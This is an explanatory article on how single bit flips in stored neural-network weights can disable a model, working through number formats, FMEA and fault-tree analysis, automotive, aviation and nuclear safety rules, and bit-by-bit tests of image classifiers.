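# Single-fault vulnerability of neural network weights and its reliability analysis

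## How weights are stored and how a bit goes wrong

A computer stores a trained neural network as a large block of numbers called weights, and in some networks changing one binary digit (bit) of one weight makes the whole model useless. A weight of 0.15625 in 32-bit floating point, a standard way to store fractions, becomes about 5.3 × 10³⁷ if the highest bit of its exponent flips from 0 to 1. A flip almost anywhere in the lower part of the same weight has a negligible effect, and *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses this contrast to introduce its tests of image classifiers.

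A single point of failure is a part whose fault alone disables a system. Reliability engineers have long had methods for finding such parts in machinery and electronics. For a block of weights, the corresponding questions are which single bits can disable the model, how likely those bits are to flip, and what protects them. Answering these questions requires knowing what a weight does and how memory represents it.

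### Weights, layers and activations

A network processes its input in a sequence of layers. In the basic kind of layer the input is a row of numbers x, the weights form a table W, and the output is another row, y = xW. Each number in y is a sum:

y_j = x₁W₁j + x₂W₂j + … + x_nW_nj

Most networks then apply a simple function to the results, such as the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and pass them to the next layer. The numbers in x and y are activations, which the network computes again for every input. Training sets the weights, which stay constant while the model is in service. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that one table in Google's Gemma 7B language model measures 3,072 by 24,576, or about 75 million weights for a single step of one layer.

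Suppose one weight in the sum for y_j becomes 5.3 × 10³⁷. The other products are negligible by comparison, so y_j is roughly that weight times its input. If the input is zero, nothing changes. If the product is negative and a ReLU follows, the ReLU outputs zero and the error may stop there. Otherwise, y_j enters every sum in the next layer, so the error can reach all of that layer's outputs. The product can also overflow. The largest finite value in FP32, the 32-bit format, is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an input above about 6.4 makes the product infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN.

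### One flip in each number format

Floating point is scientific notation in base 2. The stored bits fall into a sign s, an exponent field e and a mantissa m (also called the fraction), and the value they stand for is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

where the bias is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents. FP32 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, with a bias of 127. The weight 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its exponent field holds 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11111100, which is 252. The exponent is now 125 and the weight is 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. The highest exponent bit counts for 128 in the field, so its flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

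BF16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for machine learning, keeps FP32's eight exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to seven, so the flip has the same effect as in FP32. FP16, the older 16-bit format, has five exponent bits, ten mantissa bits and a bias of 15. In FP16, the flip changes the exponent field of 0.15625 from 12 (01100) to 28 (11100), and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹³, or 10,240. The multiplier is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which is much smaller than 2¹²⁸, but the resulting weight is still far larger than the layer's other weights, which are mostly below 1.

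Developers often quantize a trained model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. In INT8, each weight is stored as an integer from −128 to 127. A group of weights shares one scale factor, and the actual weight is the integer times the scale. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the integer by 128. For example, 3 (00000011) becomes −125 (10000011). With a scale of 0.005, the weight changes from 0.015 to −0.625. This is a large error, but the new value is still within the range that other weights in the group can take.

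| Format | Weight before the flip | After the highest exponent bit flips (INT8: top bit) | After the lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.15625 | 5.3 × 10³⁷ | 0.156250015 |
| BF16 | 0.15625 | 5.3 × 10³⁷ | 0.1572 |
| FP16 | 0.15625 | 10,240 | 0.1564 |
| INT8, scale 0.005 | 0.015 (stored as 3) | −0.625 (stored as −125) | 0.010 (stored as 2) |

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compares number formats under bit flips and explains that a flip in an integer adds a bounded error, while a flip in a floating-point exponent multiplies the value. It rates quantized formats as less resilient than plain integers because their scale factor is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there changes every weight that shares it.

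The direction of the flip matters too. The highest exponent bit is 0 for any weight of magnitude below 2, and only then does a flip make the weight grow. (A weight between 1 and 2 goes straight to infinity or NaN.) For a larger weight the bit is already 1, and the flip shrinks the weight to almost nothing. Trained weights are usually small, so the dangerous direction is the common one. In LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues, in *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, found every weight between about −0.6 and 0.6, most of them within 0.1 of zero. They flipped each of the 32 bits of one weight in turn and measured the accuracy every time. The highest exponent bit took it from 99% to about 10%, which is what guessing among ten digits would achieve. (They describe the weight as growing by a factor of 2¹²². That is the size of the result; the factor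 is 2¹²⁸.)

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) derives simple limits for the remaining bits. Flipping the lowest exponent bit multiplies or divides a number by 2, and this factor squares with each higher exponent bit, to 4, 16, 256 and so on. A sign flip produces an error of exactly twice the number's size. Flipping the highest mantissa bit changes the number by at most half its size, and this limit halves with each lower bit.

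Experiments support this ranking. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues ran a harsh test on 16 models, flipping one bit position in every number of a selected block at once. Quality stayed within their acceptable limits when the flipped bit was any of the lowest 15 in FP32, the lowest six in FP16 or the lowest four in BF16. Their main target was a block of activations inside the attention layers, so the result is better evidence for the ranking of bits than for the danger to weights. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults during training. Faults in some exponent bits raised the error of a small language model, faults in others produced NaN, and faults in the mantissa and sign bits had no noticeable effect.

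For language models, Mubarik and colleagues set their limit at a 1% rise in perplexity over the fault-free model. Perplexity is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is calculated by running the model on a passage, recording the probability p that it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and taking the exponential of the average of −ln p. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

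For a single stored weight, the arithmetic suggests that FP16 is safer than BF16, because its worst bit flip is much milder. But *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during training, found the opposite order, with FP16 faring worst and an 8-bit floating-point format best. Its explanation is that BF16's wider range reduces the worst effect of a single corrupted bit, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that one flip can multiply a BF16 weight by 2¹²⁸. The faults in that study recur throughout training, though, so the ranking may not apply to one flipped bit in a finished model.

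### Physical causes

Bits flip for several physical reasons. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and disturb a stored charge without harming the hardware, producing a wrong value called a soft error. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) also lists increased electrical resistance, which causes intermittent faults, and electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal of a wire and causes permanent faults. Mubarik and colleagues add memory cells that lose their charge too early and on-chip memory that runs at low voltage to save energy. For the stacked memory in AI accelerators, Ko and colleagues point to heat, mechanical stress and a type of driver circuit whose failure can corrupt 32 bits in one access. Intensive access to some rows of memory can also disturb the cells in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer that an attacker can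 cause on purpose. On shared hardware, including GPUs, those cells may hold another user's model.

The location of a flip matters as much as its cause. An error in a stored weight recurs every time the network reads that weight, while an error in a calculation corrupts an activation that is discarded after use. Huang and colleagues compared the two in three language models, flipping one randomly chosen bit per trial. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models' average score was 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with flips in activations during prompt processing, and 38.23% with flips in weights. The drops are modest because a random flip usually hits a harmless bit.

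A flip in an activation sometimes does more harm than a flip in a weight. This happened on ARC, a multiple-choice test in which the first generated token decides the answer, when the activation flip occurred during the generation of that token (73.41% against 75.82%). An error in a calculation can also affect later output, because a language model feeds each token it produces back in as input, and a wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the answer.

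A transient computing error does not carry over to the next request, but a flipped bit in a stored weight remains until someone reloads the weights. Even if the flip came from a particle strike that lasted an instant, normal operation never overwrites the weight. Reloading corrects a soft error, but not a defective cell that always reads 1, which will corrupt the next copy too if the correct bit there is 0.

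### Fault, error, failure

Engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, using the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the physical or logical defect, an error is the wrong value it produces, and a failure is the incorrect service that results. In the opening example, the disturbed memory cell is the fault, the weight of 5.3 × 10³⁷ is the error, and the classifier doing no better than guessing is the failure. A fault may cause no error, as when a cell is stuck at 0 and the correct bit is 0. An error may also cause no failure, and one in the lowest mantissa bit almost never will.

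A flipped bit in a weight can make a network give a wrong answer without crashing. When a flip corrupts a memory address in an ordinary program, the processor often detects that the address is invalid and stops the program. No such check applies to a weight, because every 32-bit pattern is a valid FP32 value, including infinity and NaN. The hardware multiplies and adds as usual, the last layer produces its scores, and the software picks the highest one. The user gets a label or a fluent-looking sentence with no sign of the error.

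A silent data corruption is a wrong value that no hardware or software check reports. Meta (2025) describes corruptions that occur when hardware miscomputes without leaving a detectable trace, often because of a defect in the silicon, and says that they can go unnoticed for long periods. They happen regularly at large scale. The online page *Silent data corruption* cites a report from Meta of six in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. Many memories carry an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory correct or detect a limited number of flips, but Huang and colleagues note that not all GPUs or on-chip memories have full coverage. Software can test for NaN or extremely large numbers, but neither test would catch the INT8 weight that went from 0.015 to −0.625, because −0.625 is an ordinary value for a weight.

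### Why one bit can matter when thousands of weights do not

A single bit flip can ruin a neural network, even though networks can usually withstand a great deal of damage. Developers routinely prune networks, removing weights to make them smaller and faster. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors corrupted 2,600 of the 2.5 million weights in an image classifier, which lost no more than 5% of its accuracy. In their own tests, however, they found classifiers that a single flip ruined. Ko and colleagues report that one flip at a critical position is enough to cause a significant loss of accuracy in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.

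The difference is partly due to the size of the change. Removing a weight changes it by exactly its own value, perhaps 0.05, which hardly affects a sum with thousands of terms. Flipping its highest exponent bit can change it by far more, so the number of damaged weights is a poor guide to the harm. If each of those 2,600 errors had been one flip at a random position in an FP32 weight, about 80 would have hit the highest exponent bit, so the classifier probably faced milder errors.

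The effect of a bit flip depends on more than how much it changes the weight. Even a flip that multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸ has no effect when the input to that weight is zero. A model's critical bits are those whose flip alone pushes it past a stated failure threshold, and finding them requires examining how the error affects the rest of the network.

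## How reliability engineers classify single faults

Reliability engineers trace faults in two directions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they assume that one part has failed in a particular way and follow the consequences up to the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start from a failure of the whole system and work back to the parts that could have caused it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains both methods for NASA's engineers.

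NASA adopted fault trees relatively late. Early in the Apollo programme, it calculated an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. The agency then relied on FMEA and did little work of this kind until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) after running a course on the subject for more than 200 staff and contractors.

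An invented driver-assistance unit illustrates the methods. It uses a neural network to spot obstacles and apply a car's brakes. It has one memory M that holds the weights, one processor P that runs the network, and two cameras, C1 and C2. The network needs only one working camera. Suppose that in a year of driving, about 400 hours, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁵ for M, 10⁻⁶ for P and 10⁻³ for each camera. "M fails" means that the memory supplies a wrong weight and the network can no longer recognise obstacles.

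### From part to consequence

In the crudest estimate, the failure of any part disables the unit, so the four probabilities are added to give about 2.0 × 10⁻³. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this the parts count. They describe it as an upper bound that is often very pessimistic, because designers tend to duplicate the parts that matter most.

FMEA improves on this by separating each part's failures by mode. The handbook's example is a pair of amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. In 90% of failures, the amplifier fails "open" and the other keeps working. In 5%, it shorts and the whole system fails. The remaining 5% covers 28 rarer modes whose effects nobody has worked out, so the analysts count them all as critical. Only 10% of failures are therefore counted as critical, which lowers the system's estimated failure probability from 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

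An FMEA of the driver-assistance unit might begin like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the unit | Disables the unit alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Highest exponent bit of an important weight flips | Network misses obstacles | Yes |
| M | Lowest mantissa bit of a weight flips | None that anyone could measure | No |
| P | Stops running | No braking | Yes |
| C1 or C2 | Goes dark | Unit continues on the other camera | No |
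| C1 or C2 | Freezes on a picture of an empty road | Depends on whether the unit detects it | Perhaps |

The last row shows why the failure mode matters as much as the part. A dark camera is easy to detect, but a frozen one still sends valid images. In the calculations below, we assume that the unit detects both problems and ignores the faulty camera. Only M or P can then disable the unit by itself, and their probabilities add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

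That figure leaves out the chance of losing both cameras, because FMEA covers one fault at a time. An engineer can extend the table to pairs of faults, as the handbook does for a fuel system with four valves, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that an FMEA can turn into form-filling, and that a single analyst is unlikely to find every fault in a complex system.

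Reliability engineers use "failure" for a part that does not do its job and "fault" for any unwanted state, including a part that works correctly on a wrong command. These terms differ from those of Avižienis and colleagues mostly in the level they describe. The failure of a memory chip, for example, is a fault in the unit that contains it. In a similar example from the NASA handbook, a valve's inability to open is the effect of a broken actuator, the failure mode of the valve, and the mechanism by which the fuel supply fails. Likewise, a flipped bit is an effect to the designer of a memory chip and a cause to someone studying the network.

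### From failure back to causes

A fault tree begins with a precisely worded failure, called the top event. For the driver-assistance unit, it could be "the unit does not brake for an obstacle". The analyst then identifies the immediate causes of that failure, rather than its root causes, and repeats the step for each cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues summarise the technique as "think small".

The unit does not brake if the processor fails, if the weights are wrong, or if no usable image reaches the network. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR gate. The image is missing only if both cameras fail, so C1 and C2 meet at an AND gate. Written out, the tree is

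no braking = M or P or (C1 and C2)

A cut set is any group of faults that together cause the top event. {M, C1} is a cut set, but it is not minimal, because M alone causes the top event. Removing every unnecessary member leaves three minimal cut sets: {M}, {P} and {C1, C2}. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure (IEEE, *Fault Tree Analysis*), and engineers usually examine those first.

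If the faults are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. Adding the three sets gives

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

The sum is very slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which two cut sets occur together. The exact answer is 1.199998 × 10⁻⁵, so the error is negligible here, as it usually is when failures are rare.

A different top event can give different cut sets, so redundancy against one kind of failure may not protect against another. Suppose the top event is that the car brakes for no reason, and an obstacle in either camera's image is enough to trigger the brakes. A false obstacle in one camera's image could then cause the failure, so {C1} and {C2} would become single points of failure. The handbook describes the reverse case in a pipe with two valves in a row, where any one of three faults stops the flow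 but an unwanted flow requires several faults together.

Stamatelatos and colleagues reject building a fault tree by joining the rows of an FMEA, because the rows start from whichever causes the analyst happened to list and do not show how the causes combine. They recommend using an FMEA to check a finished tree for omissions.

### Measuring the importance of a part

Birnbaum importance measures how much the system depends on a part. It is the probability of the top event if the part is certain to fail, minus the probability if the part is certain to work. For M it is 1 − 0.000002, or 0.999998. For C1 it is about 0.001, because the loss of one camera matters only if the other fails too.

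The Fussell–Vesely measure is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the part:

| Part | Probability of failure | Birnbaum importance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10⁻⁵ | 0.999998 | 83% |
| P | 10⁻⁶ | 0.999989 | 8% |
| C1 | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 8% |
| C2 | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because both cameras belong to the same cut set. Each camera is a hundred times more likely to fail than the memory, yet the memory accounts for ten times as much of the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues report similarly lopsided results in many past analyses, where fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

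M and P have almost the same Birnbaum importance although M is ten times more likely to fail. The measure does not account for the part's own probability of failure, so it is a poor guide to spending a maintenance budget. It is a better guide when somebody might cause the fault on purpose, since the attacker then decides whether it happens. A critical bit in a stored model is an extreme case, with a Birnbaum importance of nearly 1 as long as the rest of the system works, however unlikely a particle is to hit it.

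### When a shared cause defeats redundancy

The calculation so far treats the cameras as independent, but they probably came from the same factory, run the same firmware and sit behind the same windscreen. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause, such as a firmware bug or dirt on the windscreen, disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up.

The simplest model assigns a fixed share β of each part's failures to shared causes. Take β as 10%. Of each camera's 10⁻³, a shared cause then accounts for 10⁻⁴, and the remaining 9 × 10⁻⁴ is independent. The fault tree gains a new event, "a shared cause disables both cameras", which is a minimal cut set on its own. The total becomes

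10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)² + 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is more than nine times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for almost 90% of it. A third identical camera would barely help, because it would cut the independent term from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁹ but leave the shared-cause term at 10⁻⁴, assuming that the shared cause disables all three cameras. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, would probably help more.

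In a starker example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three redundant parts each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The probability that all three fail is one in a billion if the failures are independent, but it rises to one in 100,000 if 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three. Their list of real shared causes includes check valves installed backwards and not tested afterwards.

The same problem arises with spare copies of a model's weights. Suppose the driver-assistance unit kept two copies of M and could tell which one was good. Their independent failures would contribute only 10⁻¹⁰, but if 10% of failures had a common cause, the pair would contribute about 10⁻⁶. Two copies in one chip share its power supply and control circuits. If the unit loaded both copies from one corrupted file, the second copy would give no protection.

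### Fault classes and targets for cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sorts hardware faults by how they could violate a safety goal, such as "the car must brake for an obstacle". The classes apply to the driver-assistance unit as follows:

- A *safe* fault does not noticeably raise the chance of violating the goal. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit of a weight is normally one.
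- A *single-point* fault violates the goal directly, in a part that no safety mechanism covers. A critical bit in an unprotected memory is an example.
- A *residual* fault also violates the goal directly, but in a part that does have a safety mechanism, which misses this particular fault. If M had an error-correcting code, a pattern of flips that the code could not detect would belong here.
- A *multiple-point* fault causes harm only in combination with another independent fault, as when one camera goes dark.
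- A *latent* fault is a multiple-point fault that neither the car nor the driver notices. A dark camera that triggers no warning is latent, and so is a broken error-correcting circuit, since the car drives normally until a bit flips.

The standard then limits the failure rates, written λ, of these classes. The unit is the FIT, one expected failure per billion hours. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that does not violate the goal directly:

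single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ of single-point faults + λ of residual faults) / λ of all faults

*ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out that this counts multiple-point faults on the favourable side along with the safe ones, which is unusual and probably explains why there is also a metric for latent faults:

latent-fault metric = 1 − λ of latent faults / (λ of all faults − λ of single-point and residual faults)

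Both metrics are ratios, whereas the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an absolute rate. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* describes it as the sum of the single-point rate, the residual rate, and the rate at which pairs of faults combine to violate the goal. The chipmaker Infineon notes that in the 2018 edition of the standard, the PMHF is one of two alternative ways to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

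The targets depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards.

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10 FIT |

The PMHF limits are required for ASIL C and D but only recommended for B, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*. In the invented figures, the driver-assistance unit's 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ over 400 hours averages 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 30 FIT, which meets the limit for ASIL C but not for D. With the common-cause share included, the rate is about 280 FIT, which exceeds every limit in the table.

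For example, a weight memory might have a total fault rate of 500 FIT, with 1.5% of its faults dangerous and unprotected, a share taken from tests of image classifiers. Its dangerous rate would be 7.5 FIT and its single-point fault metric 98.5%. That is enough for ASIL C but below the 99% required for ASIL D, even though 7.5 FIT is under the 10 FIT limit. To reach 99%, the designer would have to cut the dangerous rate to 5 FIT, such as by protecting a third of the dangerous bits. The latent-fault metric depends on the other 492.5 FIT. If 40 FIT of that were latent, the metric would be 91.9%, which passes.

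ISO 26262 applies the single-point metric to all the hardware behind a safety goal, so adding a well-protected chip can improve it. If the weight memory is paired with a processor that also has 500 FIT of faults, only 2 FIT of them dangerous, the combined metric is 99.05%. The pair passes at ASIL D, although its dangerous rate is 9.5 FIT, compared with 7.5 FIT for the memory alone. The absolute limit restricts how much the dangerous rate can rise in this way.

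A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so even a rate as low as 10 FIT means about four failures a year across the fleet.

### Stricter rules for aircraft and reactors

ISO 26262 allows single-point faults if they are rare enough, but aviation rules do not, at least for the worst outcomes. Under FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US regulation for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must also not result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is. "Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type.

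Other sections of the regulations cover exceptions, such as an engine rotor that breaks out of its casing. For most systems, though, the rule would exclude a design like the driver-assistance unit if its failure were catastrophic, however reliable M and P were. One reason to ban such designs outright, in addition to estimating their risk, is that the estimates may be wrong. An error in the figure for M changes the calculated risk, but {M} is still a cut set with one member.

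The FAA also tightened its treatment of latent failures, because the earlier regulations could allow an aircraft to fly with a hidden fault when just one more fault would cause an accident. If two failures could together cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further redundancy is impractical. It must also show that the average probability of the catastrophe is still remote once one failure is present, and that, for any active failure, the total probability of the hidden failures that could combine with it is at most 1 in 1,000. A camera whose hidden failure probability, taken at face value, is 1 in 1,000 would only just meet that last condition.

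*10 CFR 50 App A*, the general design criteria for US nuclear power plants, requires a plant's onsite power supplies to have enough independence, redundancy and testability to perform their safety functions "assuming a single failure". The designer has to show that the safety function survives the failure, but does not have to estimate how likely the failure is. The appendix also counts several failures caused by one event as a single failure, so it covers at least some common causes. For example, a backup camera that shares a fuse with the main camera would not meet this standard, because one blown fuse would disable both.

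The three approaches would treat a critical bit differently. A carmaker could accept it if its share of the total failure rate were low enough. An aircraft manufacturer would have to make sure that its flip alone could not cause a catastrophe. A nuclear designer would assume that it had flipped and show that the plant was still safe. (These are analogies, as none of the three rules has individual weights in mind.)

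### An analysis with 128 billion rows

A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits. An FMEA with one row per bit would take about 4,000 years to fill in at one second per test. Testing every pair of bits is infeasible, since there are about 8 × 10²¹ pairs.

Engineers can group the bits by position in the number, layer and tensor (a table of weights within a layer). Position matters most because it largely determines the size of the error. Layer matters because an error near the input passes through more of the network, and tensor matters because different tables do different jobs. A model with 32 layers, seven weight tables per layer and 16 bit positions has 3,584 groups, not counting a few small tables elsewhere. Engineers can then flip a random sample of bits in each group, one at a time, and record how often the model fails. At one second per flip, a thousand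 flips per group would take about six weeks.

Such a sample gives a good estimate of the average but much weaker evidence that a group contains no critical bits. If a thousand flips cause no failure, then at 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the bits in the group are critical. The average group here has about 36 million bits, so more than 100,000 of them could still be critical. The handbook's amplifier example counts unexamined failure modes as critical, but doing the same here would classify almost the whole model as critical.

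A fault tree can narrow the search by working backwards from a failure, called the top event. Suppose the top event is that the model outputs only NaN. Some sum in the network must have produced the first NaN, perhaps after a very large weight made a product overflow. The analyst can then concentrate on high exponent bits that are currently 0, in weights whose inputs are large, which leaves far fewer bits to check than the whole model contains. A fault tree would be far harder to draw for a model that gives fluent wrong answers.

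Whether the sample is good enough depends on the threat. For random faults, the failure rate is the number of critical bits times the rate at which each one flips. If the 500 FIT in the earlier example came entirely from single flips spread evenly over 128 billion bits, each bit would have a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ FIT. With 1.5% of the bits critical, the total is the 7.5 FIT from before. With one critical bit, random flips would cause a failure about once in 2.6 × 10¹⁷ hours, so the sample could safely miss it. But an attacker who could choose which bit to flip would need only that one. A sampled average is a poor measure of this risk, and a search for the worst bits is a better test.

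### Deciding what counts as failure

The top event of a fault tree either happens or does not. Stamatelatos and colleagues argue that failure is usually easier to agree on than success, since people can dispute whether an aircraft is good enough but not whether it has crashed. Failure is rarely that clear for a neural network. A flipped bit might lower its accuracy from 76% to 75.9%, to 67%, or to the level of random guessing. Analysts have to choose how large a drop counts as failure, and the number of critical bits depends on that choice.

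The handbook advises writing down what success requires and defining failure as anything less. For a cooling system, success might mean that two of three pumps start and run for 12 hours. For a classifier, it could mean that accuracy on a named test set falls by less than 10% relative to its starting value. If accuracy starts at 76%, that puts the limit at 68.4%, while allowing a loss of ten percentage points would put it at 66%. A bit flip that lowered accuracy to 67% would therefore count as a failure only under the relative rule. Mubarik and colleagues allowed language models only a 1% rise in perplexity, which would make many more bits critical than if only unreadable output counted as failure.

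A single threshold also discards information about severity. Engineers often sort faults into four categories instead: negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic. The handbook traces this scale to a US military standard. "Critical" here is a level of harm to the system, which differs from its meaning in "critical bit". For a language model, a slight rise in perplexity might be marginal. Output of pure NaN might be less dangerous than fluent nonsense, because software can easily detect NaN.

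Newer standards extend this framework to neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, covers random hardware errors, systematic errors, and outputs that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from the same year, covers AI in safety functions more generally, but as a technical report it gives guidance and sets no requirements. A flipped bit in a car's weight memory is already a random hardware fault under ISO 26262. To classify the fault as safe or single-point, the developer has to relate some measurement on the network to a safety goal for the whole car.

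Average accuracy can be a bad choice for that measurement. Suppose the driver-assistance network is right on 95% of 100,000 test images, including 480 of the 500 that show a pedestrian. A flip that made it miss every pedestrian and changed nothing else would lower its accuracy to 94.5%. The car would no longer brake for people, but the bit would not be critical under a 10% relative criterion.

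## Image classifiers tested bit by bit

In a small network, a computer can flip every stored bit in turn and measure the result, which gives an exact count of the critical bits. Hong and colleagues did this in 2019 for eight networks that classify handwritten digits, then used shortcuts to test 11 larger image classifiers. In almost all of the 19 networks, between 40% and 50% of the weights contained a bit that, flipped alone, made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy.

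### Nineteen networks

The eight networks that classify handwritten digits use MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. These networks have about 360,000 weights in total, or 11.5 million bits. Hong and colleagues flipped each bit individually and ran the damaged network on all 10,000 test images. They counted a flip as a failure if it reduced accuracy by more than 10% relative to the undamaged network, and a weight as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits caused a failure.

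The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for the largest network, a version of VGG16 with 138 million weights that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, so Hong and colleagues took shortcuts with the larger networks. For the six networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they flipped only exponent bits and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images. For the five ImageNet networks, they also drew five random samples of 20,000 weights and flipped only the highest exponent bit of each weight. Because skipping bits can only miss critical ones, the ImageNet figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

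| Network | Images | Weights | Share with a critical bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | MNIST | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| Base network, layers twice as wide | MNIST | 85,670 | 50.0% |
| Base network with PReLU | MNIST | 21,843 | 99.2% |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 61,706 | 46.8% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR10 | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 14.7 million | 46.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 61.1 million | 47.3% |
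| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138.4 million | 42.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | 47.8% |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 27.2 million | 40.8% |

Apart from the PReLU variant, the share of vulnerable weights hardly varies between networks, even though the largest has more than 6,000 times as many weights as the smallest. Bigger networks therefore have more vulnerable weights in total. InceptionV3 has the lowest share partly because it contains side branches that matter only during training. Without them, its share is 46.5%.

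The share of bits that are critical is much smaller than the share of weights that are vulnerable, because a vulnerable weight nearly always has just one critical bit. If 47% of weights have one critical bit out of 32, about 1.5% of all bits are critical. Direct counts match this estimate. In LeNet5, 28,902 of 1,974,592 bits (1.46%) were critical, so a random bit flip has about a 1 in 68 chance of disabling the network.

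Many of these flips reduce accuracy by far more than the 10% threshold. In LeNet5, 40% of the weights had a bit whose flip removed more than half of the accuracy. In ResNet50, InceptionV3 and a third ImageNet network, DenseNet161, raising the threshold to an 80% loss barely changed the number of vulnerable weights, which remained at about half.

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the networks have a bit flip that removes over 90% of their accuracy, but in their introduction they write that all 19 do. "Most" is probably the safer reading, because the six CIFAR10 networks could lose more than 90% of their accuracy only by doing worse than a network that gives the same answer to every image. Such a network is still right on a tenth of CIFAR10 images, and the six started at 80% to 91% accuracy, so falling to 10% would be a loss of 88% or 89%.

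### Why about half of the weights are vulnerable

Flipping the highest exponent bit caused most of the damage. Hong and colleagues report the direction of the flip for five networks, and in those networks every critical flip went from 0 to 1. Most weights have a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, and in these weights the next three exponent bits are already 1. Flipping one of those bits shrinks the weight to almost nothing, much like pruning it.

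Only about half of the weights are vulnerable because of the ReLU function, even though nearly all are small enough for their highest exponent bit to be 0. For example, flipping that bit in a weight of 0.05 in the middle of a network changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. If its input is 0.4, the product is 6.8 × 10³⁶, which ReLU passes on because it is positive. This value is far larger than every other term in the next layer, so the network's answer depends almost entirely on it.

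If the weight is −0.05 instead, its input still cannot be negative, because it came through a ReLU in the previous layer, and the product is about −6.8 × 10³⁶. The next ReLU sets the result to zero, so the network loses one of its thousands of activations, which it can usually tolerate. Since trained weights are spread fairly evenly around zero, roughly half of them are positive and therefore vulnerable.

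Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing ReLU with PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero, so a huge negative number stays huge. With the rest of the network unchanged, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

The protection is also missing in the first and last layers of an ordinary ReLU network, where negative weights were vulnerable too. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error in the first layer acts like a corrupted image. The last layer has no ReLU because the network compares its scores directly. A huge positive weight there makes the network pick one class almost every time, while a huge negative weight makes it almost never pick one class. In a ten-class problem, the negative weight reduces accuracy by about a tenth, which is close to the failure threshold. With 1,000 classes, the same error would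 reduce accuracy by about a thousandth.

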